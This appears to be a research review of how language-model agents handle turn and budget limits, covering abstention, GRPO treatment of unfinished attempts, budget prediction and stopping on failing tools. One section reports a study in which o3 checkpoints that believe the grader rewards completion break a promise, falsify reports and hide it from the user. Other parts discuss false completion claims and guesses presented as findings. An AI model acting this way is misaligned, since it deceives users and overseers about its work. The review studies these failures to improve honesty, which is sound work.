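Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When both models are told that wrong guesses aren't penalized, GPT-5-mini is also more accurate. The experiment shows that the same model will abstain or guess depending on the scoring it is told about. It doesn't show what in training made the two models behave so differently without instructions.

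A second experiment illustrates why a developer might choose not to fix the problem. Four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

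Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four models were overconfident and scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. When an agent reaches its turn limit, the harness could state a threshold in its final message, but the agent would still need a realistic estimate of its chance of being right.

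GPT-5-mini's results also suggest that developers can resist the incentive accuracy benchmarks give them to build models that guess, at least for factual questions. With no instruction about scoring, the model abstained on most questions, although it answered more of them correctly when told to guess.

But an instruction can override this restraint. When GPT-5-mini failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 25% of the time with no instruction and 98% of the time when told to guess. A model's rate on one test may therefore poorly predict its behavior when a harness requires an answer.

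### Does training actually cause it?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of training directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 and everything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the models had a clear way to abstain.

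The researchers then gave the models questions that no one could answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. After training, all four models abstained less often on all three sets of such questions. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% before training and 8% after. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward.

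| Model | Abstained after standard training | Abstained after training with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |

These rates are for the same word problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Three of the models also abstained much more on unanswerable factual questions, although the problems added to training were all mathematical.

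This is good experimental evidence that training on final answers can suppress "I don't know", but weaker evidence about why. In the standard version, every problem had an answer, so a model could learn either that guessing earns more reward than abstaining or simply that every question has an answer. The second version added unanswerable problems and also rewarded abstaining on them, so it doesn't separate these explanations. A cleaner test would keep the problems fixed and change only the reward for abstaining.

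Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the impossible word problems before this reinforcement learning began, and the training made that habit worse. The errors that Kalai and colleagues attribute to pretraining may therefore also have contributed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. The researchers used checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one version's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other version's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described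 blocked tasks where the agent must either break a rule covertly or admit failure.

The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task that required the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
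| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint considered explaining that it couldn't complete the task honestly, but reasoned that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

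The comparison within each row is experimental, since the two versions began as the same model and differed only in the documents. Reversing both preferences also guards against the more innocent explanation that the model took the grader's preference as a sign of what OpenAI wanted. The growth from early to late checkpoints is less certain because it comes from a single training run, with no parallel run under a different reward. Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing or recalling the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined such explanations in related experiments on coding style and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. In those experiments, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

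The late checkpoint's 9% is encouraging because it shows the model could keep its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. But honesty that depends on this belief may not carry over to ordinary use, where an agent may think nobody is checking.

Many false reports have a simpler possible explanation that doesn't require the model to have beliefs about graders. In successful training attempts, "I have completed the task" is usually true, and GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the work. Failed attempts don't favour honesty, because false claims and admissions of failure get the same low reward. If training never separates claiming to have finished from finishing, a model could learn to end every run with that sentence, including runs that hit the turn limit, without estimating its chance of being caught.

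False claims made out of habit should persist even when the agent believes that honesty is rewarded, while calculated ones should become rare. The broken promises fit calculation better, because changing that belief changed the behaviour so much. The overclaims in long file reviews could easily be habit, because they hardly depended on how much the agent had read. An agent that has just run out of turns could be doing either, and none of these experiments tested a model in that position.

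## What does cutting an episode short teach a model?

When an agent runs out of turns during training, its attempt is left unfinished. The training method can treat that attempt as a failure, leave it out, penalise it, or estimate how it would have continued. Each choice affects whether the model learns to keep working, to answer early, or to admit that it has not finished. Researchers have mostly measured how these choices affect accuracy, so much of what follows about honesty is inference.

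### Limits in the task and limits in training

Some time limits, like the clock in an exam, are part of the task, while others exist only in training. A walking robot should be able to walk indefinitely, but developers may stop it every few hundred steps so that it can practise from other starting positions. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows that confusing the two during training gives the agent a wrong estimate of how well it is doing.

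The agents in these experiments learn a value estimate, v̂(s), which is the total reward they can expect from state s onwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target, y, which combines the reward for that step, r, with the estimated value of the next state, s′. A discount factor, γ, gives later rewards less weight. T is the time limit and t is the number of steps already taken.

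| | The task itself ends | The time limit ends the episode | The episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit belongs to the task | y = r | y = r | y = r + γ v̂(s′, T − t − 1) |
| The limit exists only in training | y = r | y = r + γ v̂(s′) | y = r + γ v̂(s′) |

In the first row, the value estimate also depends on the time left. The same state is usually worth less with one step to go than with fifty, so the agent has to see the remaining time or be able to infer it.

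In the second row, the target at the time limit includes the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet collected is called bootstrapping. Suppose developers stop a search agent after eight actions only to save computing time. The agent has found a promising lead, and from there it would find the answer 40% of the time if allowed to continue. If the answer is worth 1 and γ is 1, bootstrapping gives a target of 0.4, while treating the stop as a real ending gives 0. The same state also occurs in the middle of other attempts, where its target is about 0.4, so treating the stop as an ending makes the estimate settle between 0 and 0.4, which is too low.

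Pardo and colleagues show the difference in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move costs a point, staying put is free, and every episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that cannot see the time left always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot reach it in time. If the agent can see the time left, it stays where it is unless it has time to reach a goal. An agent that bootstraps at the limit learns to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is the best plan if the three-step limit won't apply later.

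Seeing how much time is left does not make an agent more cautious, however. In another of their problems, a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead. It can wait in a slow queue or overtake, which is faster but carries a 10% risk of a crash each time. An agent that sees the time left learns to take risks according to the time and distance remaining. It overtakes when waiting would no longer get it to the exit in time, because it then has nothing to lose. A simulated one-legged robot with a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining a little distance and then falling over. Both agents are acting to maximize their reward, like a search agent that guesses on its last turn.

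### Which kind of limit is a turn budget?

A turn limit may or may not be part of the task. If a harness will stop the agent at turn 50 in ordinary use, the limit is part of the task. A language model can often count its past turns from the conversation, but it also needs to know the limit to work out how many remain.

Developers also set turn limits just to make training faster. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about tiny details in large images by zooming in on one region after another. Lowering the training limit from 16 turns to six shortened a run from ten days to about three. The limit wasn't meant to apply to the finished model, which was allowed up to 32 turns in testing.

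Neither of the classical treatments teaches an agent to report failure. Bootstrapping trains the agent as though the episode continued, which avoids penalizing it for an unfinished search but gives it no practice in ending one. The agent learns to behave as though more turns always follow, even if it faces a real limit after training.

Treating the limit as a real ending has a different weakness, which is that the reward leaves out anything that happens afterward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race that ends after a fixed number of laps, where the best driver may cross the finish line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. A user reads an agent's report after the episode is over, so the reward also leaves out the harm from an invented answer unless it covers the truth of the report.

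GRPO cannot bootstrap because it has no estimate of how well an attempt was going when it ran out of turns. It compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average, which at best estimates how often the model succeeds from the start of the question. That average is the same for an attempt that had just found the right archive and for one that had spent its last five turns repeating the same search.

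A developer could add a second model, called a critic, to estimate values during an attempt. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) does this, but for a large model the critic adds a lot of computation. GRPO avoids one of the errors that Pardo and colleagues describe, because methods that score complete attempts do not spread value to states from which the agent cannot reach the goal. These methods still cannot learn the best behaviour in many tasks unless the agent knows how much time is left.

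### Eight attempts at one question

GRPO therefore needs a final reward for an attempt that never finished, and the usual choice is 0. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. One attempt gives the right answer and gets a reward of 1. Four give wrong answers and three run out of turns, and all seven get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other attempts gets −0.38.

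The five attempts that gave an answer have an average advantage of +0.23, while the three that ran out of turns average −0.38. Training therefore shifts the model towards answering before the limit, even though four of the five answers were wrong. If one of the four wrong attempts had ended with "not found" instead, its advantage would still have been −0.38, because only an answer can earn a reward.

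The −0.38 also discourages any sensible searches in the three unfinished attempts, one of which may have been one turn from the right answer. Lai and colleagues object to the zero reward partly because nobody knows whether an unfinished attempt would have succeeded. At the start of their training, more than 20% of attempts went over a limit, and they found that penalising these attempts "biases the model to answer prematurely".

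### Leaving unfinished attempts out

Their remedy is to mask such attempts, which means leaving them out of the training update. Each attempt's advantage A is multiplied by M, which is 1 if the attempt finished within the limits on turns and context length, and 0 if it did not:

A′ = M × A

The three unfinished attempts in the example would then have no direct effect on the model. Lai and colleagues trained their model with and without this change. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *IMAgent*. Their agent answers questions about one or more images and may make at most five tool calls in training.

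| Study | Test | Accuracy with masking | Accuracy without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | VisualProbe, hard questions | 44.4% | 32.2% |
| Lai and colleagues | VisualProbe, medium questions | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | VisualProbe, easy questions | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | V* (details in one image) | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | MIFG-QA (details across images) | 49.2% | 46.2% |
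| Dong and colleagues | M4Bench (details across images) | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | BLINK (general, several images) | 56.4% | 56.7% |

Masking helped most on the hard VisualProbe questions, where the target is small and the model often has to look in several wrong places first. It made practically no difference on BLINK.

Masking also led the model in *Mini-o3* to search for longer. Its correct attempts on VisualProbe averaged 5.5 turns with masking and 3.0 without. On the hard questions, about 14% of correct attempts took eight turns or more with masking, compared with about 1% without. Although the model trained with masking had at most six turns in training, it could use many more in testing, and its accuracy kept rising as the researchers raised the test limit from four turns to 32.

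This is good evidence that scoring unfinished attempts as failures teaches a model to stop too soon. Removing that penalty helps honesty indirectly, because a model that keeps looking will more often have a real answer to give and has less reason to settle for a guess on its third turn. But both comparisons used small models on questions about images, and they measured whether answers were right, not whether the model presented guesses as findings. The model in *Mini-o3* also could not easily have admitted failure, because on each turn it could only zoom in or give a final answer.

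Researchers have applied the same idea to single long responses, where it is called overlong filtering. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on mathematics problems with two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. Filtering clearly improved accuracy when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but the benefit mostly disappeared at 20,000.

They attribute the difference to the kinds of responses that went over the limit. At 8,000 tokens, many of the unfinished responses contained reasonable work that needed more room. At 20,000, more of them were repetitive or failed to stop, so leaving them out of training protected little useful work. This suggests that masking matters most when the training limit is tight. For agents, the equivalent would be a limit that stops many productive attempts, as the six-turn limit in *Mini-o3* did.

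### What masking leaves untaught

Masking removes a penalty, but it does not teach the model what to do at the limit, because the model gets no credit for a good closing report and no correction for failing to write one. Masking can even make an honest ending less attractive than no ending.

To see why, consider the library agent's eighth action in the group of eight from the example. It can guess 1912, reply "not found", or run one more search and hit the limit. The table gives the average advantage of each ending, using that group's mean and standard deviation.

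| Ending | Unfinished attempts score 0 | Unfinished attempts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Guess with a 3% chance of being right | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| "Not found" | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Another search, then out of turns | −0.38 | No update |

Without masking, the guess does best. With masking, training discourages both the guess and the admission but excludes the attempt that runs out of turns. As the model becomes less likely to guess or say "not found", it becomes more likely to do other things, which may include searching until the harness stops it. This is better than inventing a year, but the user still receives nothing, or whatever the harness substitutes for an answer. If the harness then forces an answer, the agent has had no practice saying that it doesn't have one.

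With masking, an agent that has a good answer still does better by giving it than by running out of turns, as long as its chance of being right is above the group's average, which is 12.5% here.

Some of the old pressure to answer also remains because Lai and colleagues compute the advantages before they apply the mask, so the unfinished attempts still pull down the group's average. In the example, the five attempts that gave an answer keep their average advantage of +0.23, and the gap between answering and running out shrinks from 0.60 to 0.23. Computing the advantages from the five finished attempts alone would close the gap, since the right answer would get +2.00 and the four wrong ones −0.50 each, which add up to zero.

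All this follows from the formulas. A direct test would have to compare agents' closing messages after training with and without masking. The nearest experiment is in *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing short segments to watch more closely. They masked training attempts that went over six turns and reduced the reward for right answers that took more tool calls than necessary. In one version they removed the penalty for extra tool calls, apparently while keeping the mask.

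| Version of the model | Average turns | Attempts over 4 turns | Attempts over 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.49 | 16.3% | 2.7% |
| After it, without the turn penalty | 2.57 | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| After it, with the turn penalty | 2.31 | 9.9% | 1.3% |

Without the turn penalty, training made attempts of more than four turns less common but attempts of more than six turns more common. This would be expected if masking stops training from discouraging attempts that run over. Zeng and colleagues report that these longer attempts often broke the limit in testing and ended with no final response. But the shares are small, and the comparison has no version without masking, so it cannot show that masking caused the increase.

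Liu and colleagues found that the effect of filtering on response length depended on the token limit. At 20,000 tokens, models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than models trained without it, which fits the idea that nothing discouraged them from running long. At 8,000 tokens, filtering made responses shorter. It also reduced the share of truncated responses that were stuck repeating themselves. They argue that penalising unfinished responses blurs the difference between a complete response and one cut off by the limit, and that filtering lets the model learn this difference properly. If the same holds for agents, masking could help them recognise when they are done, but not help them say that they have failed.

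Models can also learn to run out of turns from the examples they imitate before reinforcement learning starts. *PixelEyes* (2026) trained another image model on the example attempts from *Mini-o3*. The model often kept zooming in on the same or overlapping regions until it ran out of turns, and its accuracy on the hard VisualProbe questions fell from 34.9% to 24.5%. Masking played no part in this, since the comparison involved only the examples.

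Those examples also never showed the model an agent admitting that its search had found nothing. Lai and colleagues collected about 6,000 of them and kept only attempts that ended in a correct answer. Reinforcement learning could not easily fill this gap, because it rewarded only correct answers and left out attempts that hit the limit.

How a developer defines an unfinished attempt also matters. Dong and colleagues mask attempts that exceed the limits and any that produce no final answer. If the filter looks for an answer in a set format, it might treat a clear "I could not find this" as a missing answer. The admission would then not be penalized as a wrong answer, which is an improvement, but the model would learn nothing from it.

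### Penalties for running over

Some developers do the opposite and make unfinished attempts score worse than wrong answers. This encourages an agent to finish, but with GRPO it can also reward the agent for wrong answers.

Suppose none of the eight attempts finds the answer. Five give wrong answers and earn 0, and three run out of turns and lose 0.1 points each. Without the penalty, all eight would earn 0 and the group would have no effect on training. With it, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the unfinished attempts get −1.29. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. The penalty therefore trains the model to give a wrong answer rather than run out of turns on questions it cannot answer.

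An honest "not found" would also get +0.77 if the grader accepts it as a final answer. A penalty for exceeding the turn budget could therefore teach an agent to admit failure in time, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer that to making up an answer. Once any guess in the group is right, guessing is rewarded more than admitting failure.

*LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind to train a nine-billion-parameter web-search agent. An attempt loses 0.1 points if it lacks a final answer in the required format, as any attempt that stops before answering would. Other penalties apply to faulty tool calls, unclosed reasoning and repetition. Right and partly right answers earn up to 0.9 points, plus a small bonus for the number of tool calls. A completely wrong answer earns no bonus, so an agent cannot earn points for searching alone.

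Nong and colleagues also doubled the agent's context limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which raised the share of attempts with a valid answer from 67.0% to 99.9%. To save space, the agent keeps all its earlier reasoning but only the five most recent tool results in full. The system can also reset a long attempt that has gone badly astray, which the researchers describe as an auxiliary measure.

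A larger budget is an obvious remedy when agents often run out of turns, and it leaves fewer unfinished attempts to score. But a valid answer can still be wrong. The trained agent answered 59.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark, 38.5% on another and 35.9% on the third. Compared with the model that Nong and colleagues started from, the share of valid answers rose by about 12 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points. Some attempts that used to end without an answer probably now end with a wrong one. The training changed several things at once, so the penalty may not be responsible, and the figures don't show how many wrong answers were honest mistakes.

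The turn penalty in *Video-o3* applies only to right answers. A right answer earns 2 points if the model also picks out exactly the relevant part of the video, not counting a separate reward for correct formatting. Each tool call beyond a reference number takes off 0.05 points. A wrong answer earns nothing from this part of the reward, so the penalty cannot make a quick wrong guess score higher than a slow failure.

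As the comparison above showed, this cut the share of attempts over six turns from 4.8% to 1.3%. In a related comparison without the initial training on examples, it also raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. For an agent that must work within a limit, this looks like a better penalty than a deduction for every unfinished attempt. But it doesn't help with the attempts that still fail. In testing, a model that reaches the limit of eight tool calls is told that it must give its best answer.

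Another approach is to grade whatever the agent has done when it reaches the limit. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a command-line agent that can take more than 300 turns on a task. When the agent completes the task or reaches a limit, a program checks the machine's state and counts how many of the task's tests pass. An agent that runs out of turns after repairing most of a system therefore earns more than one that has repaired nothing. In an earlier training campaign with a pass-or-fail reward, the model never did better than it had before reinforcement learning.

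This largely removes the incentive to rush out an answer, since a hurried claim of success does not make any tests pass. Yang and colleagues also use a critic, so they could in principle have bootstrapped at the limit, but checking the work is more direct. Some attempts still drop out of training because the system starts more than it needs and cancels the slowest. The tests also check only the state of the machine, so an agent that stops with half of them passing gets the same reward whether its last message describes the missing half or claims that everything works.

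## Do agents notice a shrinking budget and stop for good reasons?

To report honestly that it won't finish, an agent has to predict the failure while it still has turns left, then use one of them for the report instead of searching until the harness stops it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models predict failure late or not at all. Even when they recognise that a search isn't making progress, they usually continue.

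### Predicting whether the budget is enough

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models to estimate, partway through a task, how much more of their budget they would need. They first recorded each model attempting the task without a budget. Then they replayed the attempt up to each turn except the last, showed the model the limit and what it had used so far, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on how much more it would need to finish. The model could also answer "impossible".

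The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering search questions, repairing real software from SWE-bench, and running a simulated warehouse. The first three had token budgets. In the warehouse, the agent had to reach a cash target within limits on time, spending and storage.

If an attempt succeeded, an estimate scored points only when the true remaining cost, R, lay between the two bounds:

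score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R

The score cannot fall below zero. If the agent needed 1,000 more tokens, an estimate of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while an estimate of 500 to 900 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000. An answer of "impossible" also scores zero.

For failed attempts, Lin and colleagues checked whether the model had answered "impossible". They combined precision (the share of its "impossible" answers that were right) and recall (the share of hopeless situations it identified) into an F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect predictor.

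| Model | Software repair | Search questions | Puzzles | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.8% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 0.0% | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 21.2% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 30.9% | 20.4% | 56.0% |

Half of the warehouse targets were unreachable by design, so a model that always answered "impossible" would score 66.7%, higher than any of the five models did. On the search questions, three models never correctly predicted a failure. Most of those attempts lasted only two to four turns, which left little time to notice one.

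The models' predictions were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much more budget the task would need more often than they overestimated it. On failed attempts, they still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Models that were better at a task were not always better at estimating how much budget it would use. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but actual usage fell within its estimated range 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

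The warnings are still useful when they come. Lin and colleagues used the recorded attempts to calculate what would have happened if a harness had stopped each one at the first "impossible".

| Model | Failed attempts stopped early | Tokens saved on failed attempts | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |
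| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |

The last column covers successful attempts and gives the share of individual predictions that were "impossible". Stopping at these predictions would have lowered the models' success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which seems acceptable given the tokens saved. Most of the savings came from the warehouse and software tasks, and almost none came from the search questions.

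The first column matters more for honest reporting. The five models predicted failure at some point in 550 of their 1,094 failed attempts. In the other 544, they never did, so an agent that relied on its own warning would have had no reason to start writing a report.

These figures probably make agents look better than they would in normal use, because the researchers asked for an estimate at every turn and offered "impossible" as an answer, which doesn't normally happen. The estimates also came from replayed records, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that expects to fail would tell its user.

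### Training the prediction

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easier versions of the puzzles. After seeing examples with correct estimates, it could tell feasible attempts from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the answer format, since half of the test cases were impossible and random guessing would have scored 50%.

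Estimating the cost was harder. The true cost fell within the model's bounds 10.5% of the time before training and 47% of the time after training with reinforcement learning added. The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on puzzles and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they earned on the original task.

Reinforcement learning without the initial examples failed completely. In most of these runs, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, even though a correct "impossible" earned only 0.2 points and a good estimate could earn up to 1.8. This was probably because giving up earned more on average. Half of the training cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned an average of 0.1 points, while always giving bounds that contain the true cost 10.5% of the time would earn at most 0.09.

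### Searching a source that never helps

An agent might fail to stop because it doesn't realise that its search is going badly, or because it realises and carries on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, set out to separate these explanations. (They are a different team from the one behind AgentDecept.)

The agents answered questions that require two facts, such as one about a person and another about that person's band. Each question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent had a budget of eight actions. With each one, it could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer.

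The researchers then broke the search tool by making it return paragraphs that belonged to other questions. Depending on the condition, the tool was always wrong, recovered after one, two or three bad results, worked for two results and then failed for good, or worked throughout. An agent therefore does poorly in some conditions if it gives up at the first bad result, and in others if it never gives up.

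After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result was useful, so the agent never saw the question. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also called a needed paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply rejecting every result. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, at 57%.

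They rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the rest, they kept searching until their actions ran out. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, did somewhat better, answering 29 of 165. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, but it still used up its budget on 29 of 65 questions.

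The models' own estimates of their chances don't fully explain this. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances higher if it answered immediately than if it continued, but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Stopping at the same step after different evidence

Counting how many bad results an agent gets before it stops can be misleading. Suppose an agent always answers on its sixth action, whatever it has found. If its tool fails from the start, it will have gotten five bad results by then and will appear to have stopped because of them.

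Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. They call the difference Δ:

Δ = P(answers now, all results useless) − P(answers now, an earlier result useful)

Δ is zero for an agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results are piling up. A negative Δ may be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. In a separate analysis that accounted for this, each further useless result still did not make the three smaller models more likely to answer.

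The original prompt included neither the eight-action limit nor the rule that a missing answer counts as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously unreasonable. The researchers tried several changes.

| Model | Δ with no change | Δ with the budget stated | Δ with a stopping rule stated | Δ with the rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
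| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The stated budget included the limit, a countdown after every result, and a warning that a missing answer would count as wrong. With it, the three smaller models did answer, but 51–79% of their answers with the failing tool came on the last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many searches but got no more questions right.

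These models notice a budget when the harness shows it to them, but they treat it as a deadline. This partly helps honest reporting, since a countdown does get the agent to write a final message. But the agent writes it after using every search it was allowed, so it has no action left for anything else. Qwen3-32B instead answered around the sixth action, and only about one step later with the doubled budget.

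The stopping rule told the agent to answer from its own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Two models partly followed the rule when it appeared only in the prompt. Showing the agent a running count of useless results did not help either.

When the harness enforced the rule, it counted the agent's own judgments and removed every action except finishing after five judgments of "useless" in a row. Agents then typically answered on the sixth action whether the budget was 8 or 16, although Qwen2.5-7B often answered earlier without being forced. Enforcement guarantees a positive Δ because the harness does the stopping, so the change in accuracy is more informative. Averaged over the six conditions, accuracy rose for every model, including from 26.3% to 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the small gain for Claude Sonnet 5 could have been chance.

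Enforcing the rule does not always give the highest accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B reached 32.8% when it was only told its budget, compared with 23.7% when the rule was enforced. The rule can also stop an agent too soon. In a test where the tool recovered only after five bad results, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

Real search tools also fail less obviously than this one. In a harder version, the bad results were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The four open models recognised these results as useless 84–97% of the time, and after five of them in a row they still answered at most 23% of the questions.

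The enforced rule has a practical advantage for eliciting an honest report because it triggers while the agent still has actions left. The harness could use one of those actions to have the agent report what it tried and what is missing. Zhang and colleagues used the rule only to request an answer.

### When a forced answer is right

Those forced answers complicate the case for admitting failure. With the tool that never worked, the rule forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 284 questions. It got 114 of them (40%) right, although its searches had returned nothing useful. Without the rule, it searched until its budget ran out on 282 of the same 284 questions. In one of these runs, it recalled at the sixth step that a man called Barlow was in a band, a fact it needed for the answer, but kept searching.

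If the harness had required "not found" instead, users would have lost 114 correct answers. A user might well want an answer that is right 40% of the time if it comes with a label such as "My searches found nothing. From memory, I think it was this." Without the label, the user can't tell the 114 right answers from the 170 wrong ones and will probably assume they all came from the search.

The study's scoring counted wrong and missing answers equally as failures, so it could not reward such a label or a refusal to guess. Under a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the 284 forced answers would earn

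114 − 170L

which is above zero only if L is less than about 0.67. With a penalty of one point, they would lose 56 points in total, and saying "not found" every time would have been better. The three smaller models were right only 15–17% of the time when forced to answer at this stage, so for them the break-even penalty is about 0.2.

A model that could tell which answers it remembered would beat both policies by answering those and admitting failure on the rest. The experiment didn't test whether the models could do this.

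Under pressure to finish, some of the smaller models submitted the word "answer", which they had copied from the instructions. Zhang and colleagues treated this as a formatting error and asked for an actual answer. The second request turned 3,254 of these placeholders into real answers, of which 545 were right. About five in six of the new answers were wrong, and they would have looked like any other answer, whereas a placeholder is obviously useless.

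Agents can also answer from memory too early. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with the broken tool, compared with 11% when the mode was off. But when the tool would have recovered after two bad results, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real results. It stopped sooner, but not because it used the evidence better. Zhang and colleagues warn that answers from memory are not automatically safe, because what a model remembers can be outdated or wrong.

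### Methods that spend the budget well but require an answer

Other researchers have built the stopping decision into the agent. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, did so without any training. They took the tree search from *Spend Less, Reason Better* and added a controller, a program outside the model that chooses between searching again, breaking the question into parts, and answering. It gives each option a score:

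score = (expected progress + structural signals − budget penalty) / cost

The structural signals include whether the question depends on an intermediate fact and whether the agent is repeating itself. The penalty discourages further searching when the budget is tight. The controller also blocks answers that seem premature.

The budgets in these tests were very small, from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, and any overrun counted as a failure. With two calls and 300 tokens, Qwen3-32B's answers averaged 0.52 for word overlap with the reference answers across four sets of questions. Removing the controller's budget penalty, which takes the remaining budget into account, lowered the score to 0.38, a bigger drop than removing any other part of the controller.

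The harness does not give the agent an honest way to fail. When the budget runs out, it forces an answer from the gathered evidence, as the harness in *Spend Less, Reason Better* does, and accepts only a single line containing that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the line must be exactly "yes" or "no". Fang and colleagues say that part of their system "abstains", but they mean that it does not rewrite the agent's answer.

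*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AnySearch, a single agent trained with reinforcement learning that adapts to whatever search budget it is given. During the first 100 training steps, the agent saw how many searches it had used and how many remained, and was instructed to consider whether another was worthwhile. The budget gradually fell from five searches to one. For the remaining 400 steps, the agent was told only its total budget at the start, and training focused on the budgets where it was doing worst.

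The reward has four parts:

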